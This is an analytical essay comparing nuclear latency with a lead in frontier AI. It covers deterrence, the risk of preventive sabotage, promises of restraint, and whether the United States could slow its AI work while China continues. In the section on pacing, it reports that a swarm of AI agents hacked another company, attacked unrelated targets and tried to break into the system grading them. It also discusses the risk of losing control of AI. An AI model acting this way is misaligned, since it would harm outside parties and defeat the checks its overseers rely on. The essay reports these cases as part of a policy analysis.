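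Volpe's three main cases are Japan, North Korea and Iran. In the 1960s Japan used the possibility of a Japanese bomb to press the United States to return Okinawa, which it did in 1972. North Korea got fuel oil and the promise of reactors for freezing a modest programme in 1994, but by 2007, when its capability was much greater, it was reluctant to disable the programme. Iran's case shows that a state with an advanced programme can still reassure others, but it has to make large concessions early for modest rewards. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) adds other American allies that tried Japan's tactic, including Australia, Italy and West Germany. In 1975 the CIA predicted that such cases would become more common.

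Volpe's evidence comes from detailed histories, mostly of bargaining with the United States, which was unusually keen to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could afford to pay. A state whose main rival is poorer or more ruthless might be raided rather than offered a deal. Libya also does not fit the theory neatly, since it won relief from sanctions by giving up machinery that had never enriched uranium. A state that bargains this way also loses its leverage as it carries out its side of the deal, as Ukraine did.

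Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) focuses on whether latent nuclear capability deters attack. It presents statistical and historical evidence that this capability can strengthen deterrence and give a state more influence, but can also set off conflicts and arms races. The effect depends largely on whether rivals believe the state will stop short of building a bomb if they leave it alone.

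Japan has kept enrichment and reprocessing technology under inspection for decades, and nobody has attacked its nuclear plants, though it also has an American security guarantee. Iran had a similar capability in 2025, but it was enriching uranium far beyond what its power stations needed and had no such guarantee. A state that wants latent capability to protect it therefore has to limit how it uses the technology as well as master it.

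### What the numbers cannot settle

These studies compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, or follow states that acquire them. None measures what happens when a state gives up working weapons, and giving them up may not reverse the effect of gaining them. A state that disarms may win new allies and aid, or it may look weak in a way that a state that never armed does not.

There are too few cases to measure the effect directly. Only South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan have built or inherited nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and Russia later invaded Ukraine. If these four states were a random sample, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the risk of invasion would run from about 1 percent to 81 percent. They were not a random sample, because three of them could not have launched the missiles they gave up, and South Africa dismantled its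 bombs only when the danger was receding. No state without an ally's protection has yet given up usable nuclear weapons while a serious enemy threatened it, and researchers would need such cases to learn how much protection a state loses by disarming.

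## Whether a lead in frontier AI protects its holder or invites attack

A nuclear arsenal keeps most of its protective value when a rival builds a bigger one. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but that does not make North Korea easier to invade, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Frontier AI probably works differently. A model that finds flaws in a rival's software is much less useful if the rival has a model that finds and repairs them first. The gap between the two states' models matters most, so a state that stops improving its own can lose protection as its rival's improve.

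Much of the debate is about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of them far better. The table applies the five premises of the protective argument to nuclear weapons and to AI.

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would coerce the state if they could do so safely | Depends on the rival | Depends on the rival |
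| The capability can do them unacceptable harm | A few warheads that survive an attack are enough | Probably only with a large lead |
| Rivals believe the threat | Yes if the owner's survival is at stake, less so for smaller matters | More easily for small harms, which the attacker can limit or deny |
| Nothing else protects the state as well | Often true of a state with no reliable ally | False for a nuclear-armed state, unless AI can prevent retaliation |
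| The state survives the period of acquisition | Attacks are rare but have hit several weak states | The leading states can retaliate, but the period has no clear end |

Attacking a country becomes much riskier after its first nuclear test. AI development has no such clear milestone, so a country could remain a target for as long as it leads.

### What a leader could do with its lead

The next table separates what AI had demonstrated by late 2026 from what some writers expect. It draws on *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), and an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official.

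| Means of pressure | Shown by late 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Anthropic's Mythos model finds vulnerabilities in software | Disabling a rival's early-warning or command networks |
| Intelligence | Machine learning sorts satellite images and narrows the search for mobile missile launchers | Tracking every launcher and submarine at once |
| Weapons design | AI writes software and has made discoveries in mathematics and physics | Military hardware at a tenth of the cost by the mid-2030s |
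| Economic weight | AI agents do much of the programming that goes into new AI | A century of technological progress in ten years |

Cyberattacks have a drawback for coercion that Soviet germ weapons also had, which is that the attacker cannot reveal exactly what it has. If it names the flaw it means to exploit, the target will repair it. The leader in AI can demonstrate its model's general skill, but the target then has to guess whether its own systems are at risk. However, a cyberattack can be small, temporary and hard to trace, so a government that would dismiss a nuclear threat over a trade dispute might take seriously a threat to disrupt its ports.

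Better weapons would help a leader most against states without nuclear arms. Even against those states, Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. A larger economy also has limits as a means of coercion. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give way on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

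### Could AI overcome nuclear retaliation?

Those limits would disappear if AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a lead in superintelligence to provide one, with a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the power a country would have if it alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' power over the Aztecs.

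To get such an advantage over a nuclear power, the leader in AI would have to stop that power from retaliating. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to do that and the obstacles to each.

- **Destroy the weapons first.** AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But they hide in tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar, and one survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers can hide under netting or among decoys.
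- **Cut off the orders to fire.** AI might help hackers get into command networks. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed.
- **Shoot down the missiles.** AI could help tell warheads from decoys. But the defender has less than half an hour, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Even a shield against North Korea's small arsenal might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

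An attacker would have to succeed almost completely, and it could not rehearse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth attempting. If π is the chance of disarming the rival, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt, the strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. Leaving aside the resources spent on the attempt, the gain from winning would have to be at least two-thirds as large as the damage from retaliation to justify attacking. Few governments whose own cities are at risk would value winning that highly. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would improve the odds, but the attacker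 would have to rely on it without having tested it.

Pimpale thinks such a strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s, because AI could make the necessary hardware cheap. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender loses the spending race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. The leader could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

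Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two American launch companies he examines, research and overheads account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale argues, however, that much of the price of parts also reflects design and testing, and that military products have more paperwork to cut.

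The speed of AI-driven progress is a more serious worry. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A paper published by OpenAI imagines AI making undersea sensing improve ten times faster by 2030. In that scenario, before the last of the twelve planned submarines went on its first patrol, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when the submarines retired.

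Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very rapid progress could create a dangerous period. However, many countermeasures are quick and simple, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, which no missile shield would stop. Patell and Guest take their definition of decisive advantage from forthcoming work by Coates. They report that Coates also thinks the technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) finds a lot of hype in the AI industry's claims about deterrence.

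The sceptics have the better case, unless AI improves weapons much faster than rivals can react. If a nuclear-armed state that holds back on AI can still retaliate with its nuclear weapons, an AI leader cannot safely invade it or try to overthrow its government, though the leader may be able to press it harder on smaller matters. States without nuclear weapons lack this protection.

A state also has to trust its own deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert if AI made warheads easier to find. In a commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib expect states to take large risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states confident in that ability are less likely to build AI into their nuclear forces in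 dangerous ways. A state that wants to slow its AI development could therefore make itself safer by spending some of the savings on quieter submarines and better decoys.

### The argument that a lead invites sabotage

Even a leader that never gained a decisive advantage could frighten its rivals into acting. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each claim is if the previous ones hold.

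1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China will therefore sabotage American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

This argument leads to a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that both countries develop it slowly together, with each able to sabotage the other.

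Multiplied together, Delaney's estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that the prediction is right. They also imply about a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a prediction can probably be wrong even when each step in the argument for it is likely.

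The possible attacks include hacking a data centre, killing researchers, firing missiles and setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. Threatening them works only if the developer would be better off stopping than being attacked. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that it may not be, because halting a project sets the developer back about as much as sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that rivals can limit the threat to the riskiest methods, especially "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. A developer that complied could continue with safer methods. This is a good answer if the rival would leave the safer work alone.

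Deciding when to strike is also hard, because a developer could expand its data centres and automate its research gradually without crossing an obvious line. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and argue that vague warnings can also deter. No enemy has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has not specified exactly what would provoke it to retaliate. This is weak evidence that vague warnings deter, because rivals may have had other reasons to hold back.

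Rivals also can't easily see how far a project has got. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its cheap models, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI data centres are huge and hot, and that most AI companies have poor security. Satellites can find the buildings, but rivals would need spies to learn what is running inside. A developer might also move its work underground or spread it over many sites, though Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so long that the developer would fall behind.

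Critics worry most about escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are partly right, since a frightened rival might consider sabotage even if no one had published a theory about it. But the theory also favours leaving AI projects open to attack, which would be a serious mistake if the rival had never planned an attack.

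Several RAND researchers doubt that a lead in frontier AI would invite attack. Patell and Guest place an article by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and colleagues at the low end of the range of opinion on how likely preventive war is. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results and then try to put them to better use, and that bombing the laboratories would interrupt the supply of results. He also thinks both countries' nuclear arsenals would do much to discourage large attacks, though not small or deniable ones.

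Israel and the United States bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking nuclear-armed China in 1969 but did not. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, hidden sabotage of either country's AI projects is much more plausible than an air raid.

Slowing down would not necessarily make a leader safer from attack. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge one another's progress, and that fast and open development might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is a stronger objection to slowing down in secret than to slowing down under inspection, because inspection would reduce the uncertainty.

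### Can a leader promise not to use its lead?

Instead of slowing down, a leader could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, to try to remove their reason to attack. Patell and Guest, who examine this option for the United States, call such a threat "trampling". The leader would face an extreme assurance dilemma, because the promise would have to hold when nobody was strong enough to punish the leader for breaking it.

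In one model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

The leader can commit itself to a promise not to dominate other countries by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks the promise. A public pledge, for example, puts its reputation at stake. The penalty restrains an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gains from domination. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

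Sunk costs, which the leader bears whatever it does later, work even less well. An aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, so it would accept the same losses, wait, and then dominate its rivals. Putting assets where others can seize them is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would lose them if it broke its promise, unless it was strong enough to take them back.

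A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible or nearly so. The leader would build only AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that refused to help with it even if its operators asked. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need proof that no secret system existed, that ordinary research would not yield a usable weapon, and that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits.

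Two problems run through all of this. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. A penalty that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions change. Even if the leader is sincere now, the rival will hold back only if

p ≤ c / V,

where p is the chance that the leader later turns aggressive, c is the rival's cost of fighting now and V is its loss from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as fighting, the rival will accept a risk of no more than 10 percent. Elections alone could make that hard to promise. Britain and the United States made their bargain with Libya in 2003, and by 2011 hardly anyone in the White House mentioned it.

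A rival that doubts the danger is easier to reassure. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use it. The overall risk is 15 percent, which is above the limit. If an imperfect promise halves the chance of use, the risk drops to 7.5 percent and the rival holds back. It is also a little reassuring that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* credits ethical and political constraints. But the United States had few bombs then, so it was less tempted than it would be with a decisive advantage in AI.

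Patell and Guest's measures mostly restrain how a leader uses AI, whereas pacing restrains how fast it develops AI. If a leader restrains only its use, it keeps the protection of its lead, but its rivals have to trust every future government to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals never would, and say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Slowing development gives up some of that protection, but leaves rivals with less to fear whoever is in power. Rivals can probably check a slowdown more easily too, because frontier models need large data centres, though they would still worry about hidden ones. However, a company or country that slows down keeps its chips and staff and can quickly recover what it gave up, so its rivals are reassured only while the slowdown lasts.

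### Losing control of the AI

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in an AI race: a rival may overtake the state, a war may start, or people may lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third has no close nuclear counterpart, because a nuclear weapon can go off by accident but cannot pursue goals of its own. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing also makes racing dangerous, since a superintelligence that could overpower every rival army could also overpower its owner.

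The illustrative model of building and restraint did not include this danger. With it, building lowers the expected loss only if

T × a × A + q × Q < (N − T) × (r − k) × L,

where q is the chance of losing control and Q is the resulting loss. Take the earlier case of a 30-year horizon, five years of building and a 2 percent yearly chance of attack. The cost of attacks is 0.1 and the coercion avoided is worth 0.5, so building looks clearly better. If losing control would be a hundred times as bad as one act of coercion, a 0.4 percent chance of it cancels the whole advantage.

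That calculation assumes that a state can escape the danger by holding back, but AI that slips out of one country's control could harm every country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe restrains nobody. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, greater expected damage makes both sides more cautious. The model fits two rivals who would press on whatever the other did, but it fits much less well if each is hurrying mainly because the other is. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American haste could start a race that China might otherwise have avoided.

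## The United States slowing frontier AI while China continues

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

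He did not propose a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take the time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. In 2023, he thought, a slowdown would have been pointless, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

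1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

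The heads of rival companies agreed within hours, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI said the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued the opposite, saying that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary.

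Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. In the essay that Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*, he answers that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead and "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

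### Objections in Washington and Beijing

President Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they build, but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

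Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he thinks the United States can use some of its own lead to work on safety. He said in an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead can take six months to make its AI safe and still be ahead, whereas a country level with its rival has no good options.

China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry saw further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Chinese commentators then argued that the two American camps wanted the same thing. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down and said that they "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

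The Chinese reading is right that Amodei wants chip controls to hold China back, but it does not explain why he would let outsiders inspect his own company or why the hacking incidents worried him. Still, a request to slow down that comes with tighter chip controls will not reassure a rival who suspects a trick. Scott Singer, who discusses the politics with Anton Leicht in the Carnegie Endowment's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), thinks Beijing's refusal may not be permanent, because Chinese companies may start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

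### The case against slowing alone

The fear that a slowdown would expose the United States to coercion rests on a chain of four claims:

1. China goes on developing AI at full speed.
2. It overtakes the United States.
3. Its lead lets it make demands that the United States cannot safely refuse.
4. The United States cannot catch up before China makes them.

LawAI describes how the second claim gained force when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, which many Americans took as proof that China had caught up. Bauschard finds the third claim vague. A country can lead in cyberattack, robotics or the number of factories using AI without leading in all of them, and a particular gap matters only if it lets the leading country do something its rival cannot counter. American nuclear forces would guard against the gravest threats, as they did after the United States gave up germ weapons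 in 1969, but they would do less against small demands backed by cyberattacks.

In a game-theoretic version of the argument, no government could rationally slow down, however dangerous it thinks AI is. Rivals who distrust each other can still keep a bargain if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because whoever cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But a race to superintelligence might have an end. If the first country past some threshold improves its AI so fast that nobody can catch up, it will be too late for the others to punish it for cheating.

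Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 a year to each side, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before. All future restraint is then worth 10. If secretly racing ahead gives a side a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 100, cheating is worth 20 on average, which is more than restraint is worth.

Another part of the argument is that nobody could detect the dash in time, because dangerous AI research looks like ordinary software work until it succeeds. A government that cannot estimate the chance of cheating might then choose the policy it would regret least if it turned out to be wrong. The table gives invented losses for the United States. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss in the same column.

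| | China holds back | China races in secret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| United States races | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The United States should race under this rule, but the table assumes that whoever builds the AI can control it. Suppose instead that the AI might be uncontrollable, and that both countries would then lose 200 if either raced. If the United States raced when China would have held back, its regret would be 200, far more than the 70 it risks by slowing, so the rule would favour slowing. The rule is therefore little help in deciding, because its result depends on which disaster is the largest in the table.

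Defenders of the argument reply that a pause leaves the race to the most reckless competitor. That is true only if China would race regardless of what the United States did. Its defenders also treat slowing as a decision that a country cannot revise. A country that slows while it is ahead can watch its rival and speed up again, so much depends on the size of its lead.

### What a ninefold advantage in compute buys

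The United States leads China by a few months in AI research and by much more in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the compute lead at about nine to one and concludes that the United States can probably tolerate a slowdown. He means something like a cap on the compute that companies devote to research, while they continue to put AI to use.

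Parrack, who published his analysis with the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' AI is equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures fit a rule in which speed rises with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87), so four times the compute doubles the speed.

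On that rule, the American lab, which has 3.5 times the Chinese lab's research compute, could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 percent of its current research compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and would have the remaining 43 percent for safety and security.

Compute also determines how many copies of an AI model a country can run. Call China's total 1 and the American total 9. If China spends half of its compute on research and one American lab matches that amount, the ratio of what remains is

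(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

The United States could then run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces as China. But several American labs compete at the frontier, and each would probably want to match China's spending. If four did, the ratio would fall to (9 − 2) / 0.5, or 14.

The starting ratio of nine roughly matches other estimates. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* puts the American advantage at about ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has 77 percent of total capacity and China has 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4.

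| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Deployment ratio if one American lab matches China's research | If four labs do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (Parrack) | 17 | 14 |
| 6.4 (from RAND's shares) | 12 | 9 |
| 3 (invented, if chip controls fail badly) | 5 | 2 |

Even in the middle row, the United States still has a large advantage. Parrack suggests it could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This works only while the two countries' models are about equally good. If a Chinese model could find software flaws that American models missed, running more copies of the American models might not help much. Private companies also own most American compute and use it to serve customers, so in a crisis the government would need some way to access it.

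Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow progress at all. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. If more careful work avoids such setbacks, it could be as fast as rushing. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one company's setbacks in a single year.

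### How the advantage could shrink

China might pool its compute in a national project while competition law stopped American companies from doing the same. If five American companies had equal shares of the 9 units, and each used half of its 1.8 units for research, each would have 0.9 units for research. A Chinese project with half the country's compute would have 0.5, so on the square-root rule each American company would still be about a third faster. If China put all its compute into the project, it would be slightly faster than any single American company, but it would have no compute left to run AI for anyone else.

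Copying is a bigger problem. Chinese labs can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Chhabra told a Senate committee in 2025 that they were doing this to make up for their shortage of compute. They might also steal algorithms, or the files that make up a finished model. Parrack says that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state, and that nobody can rely on the American lead until they are.

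Copying may already have weakened the lead. If American labs do research almost twice as fast, they should be pulling away, yet Chinese models have stayed only months behind. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that a method that helps both sides equally does not offset a tenfold gap in compute, so a lab with less compute can catch up only through methods that help it more. Copying is one such method, because the leader has nobody to copy.

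But copying also makes a unilateral slowdown less risky, since Chinese labs would have less to copy. *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, slowing those models might slow both countries without a treaty. The article calls this speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American work, and Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use.

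Chip controls are meant to preserve the United States' lead in computing power. Advanced chips are a chokepoint, a supply that one side controls and the other cannot soon replace. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, and the controls do the second, which leaves the United States more room to slow down. However, smugglers have brought chips into China despite the controls, and Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries.

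Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. Under either forecast, a US slowdown of a year or two would end before China reached that level of production, but a decade-long slowdown would need China to agree to hold back too.

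The United States might also fail to notice that it had lost its lead. Public tests cover only the models that companies release or let others examine, and a Chinese lab could keep its best model for its own research. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes that both countries have equally capable AI. A Chinese model that doubled the speed of research compared with its American rivals would slightly more than cancel the American advantage in compute. A country that slows down relying on its lead therefore needs good intelligence about its rival's unreleased models.

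### How long a slowdown could last

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by four to eight months, time it could use to slow down. If the United States stopped completely, the group thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because it would have nothing new to copy. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

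A slowdown that stops short of a halt lasts longer. If China needs L months to catch up with a country that has stopped, and American labs work at a fraction s of the Chinese pace, the lead lasts

L / (1 − s) months.

The table uses a 12-month lead. Its last column assumes the United States needs six months to notice the danger and get back to full speed.

| American pace as a share of China's | Months until the lead is gone | Months before the United States must change course |
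|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 12 | 6 |
| 50 percent | 24 | 18 |
| 75 percent | 48 | 42 |

The gentler slowdowns last longer but do not delay dangerous AI any longer in total. In each case the United States reaches the end of its lead about a year later than it would have at China's pace. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing alone can gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

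Under one of the group's proposals, American companies could slow down severely without quickly giving up their lead. They would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would incidentally add as much progress as another 5 percent. A lab with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute would therefore have the equivalent of 35 percent of the rival's total compute for improving capabilities. If the rival spends half its compute on this work, the American lab has 0.7 times as much for it and, under the square-root rule, progresses at about 84 percent of the rival's speed.

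That is surprisingly close, but the rule may not hold for such a deep cut, because training a frontier model takes a lot of compute at once. China could also pool its compute. The table is based on steady progress, but if AI starts doing most AI research, a gap that used to take a year to close might close in weeks, so the last part of the lead is the most dangerous to give up.

Recovery would probably be quick, because the United States, like North Korea during its freeze, would still have what it needed to restart. It would take longer if companies had stopped building data centres or their researchers had left, but Amodei's plan requires neither. Politics might cause more delay. Recovery could take more than six months if Congress had written the limits into law, or if officials disagreed about whether China was catching up.

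Quick recovery also carries a risk. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international slowdown could leave a great deal of compute unused for research, and that AI might then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Each side would have to fear how much progress the other could make in the first few weeks after work resumed.

### Bargaining for mutual restraint

With an agreement, the United States would not need to ration its lead, but each country would need to know that the other was complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, doubts that they could agree on a general speed limit. She proposes that they agree in advance which warning signs should make them slow down, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating easy enough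 to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that neither country gains by it.

How good the detection must be depends on what a cheat could win. If undetected cheating brings a gain of G and detected cheating a penalty of P, then cheating does not pay as long as the chance of detection is greater than

G / (G + P).

A 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating when the gain equals the penalty, but when the gain is 99 times the penalty, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 99 percent of the time. This is why Amodei, according to The Patriot Post, wants any international deal to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent, which favours narrow deals for now.

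China would also need a reason to sign a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. The paper proposes that Washington be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. This is compellence, and it runs into the assurance dilemma. Chip controls are an obvious tool because Chinese labs are already short of compute, but they can win a concession only if Washington would relax them in return. Amodei and Bessent want to stay ahead of China in any case, and controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to slow down.

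Relaxing the chip export controls would narrow the United States' lead, and China could keep the chips if the deal broke down. Washington could reduce that risk by selling chips only to data centres that both countries' inspectors can monitor. However, each country would have to accept inspectors on its own territory.

The two governments have an official dialogue on AI, with talks planned for September 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use it to discuss pacing, and the Institute for Progress wanted them to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The Associated Press reported in mid-September that Trump and Xi Jinping were also expected to discuss AI governance at a summit. Both governments had just rejected calls for a slowdown, so neither was likely to propose one.

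A verifiable agreement may also become less likely while they talk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He has in mind an agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. This is feasible today because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and most of those chips sit in large data centres. Barnett sorts the possible losses by how hard they would be to undo.

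| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| States refuse international inspection | Yes |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| AI chips spread to places that nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Society comes to depend on advanced AI | With difficulty |
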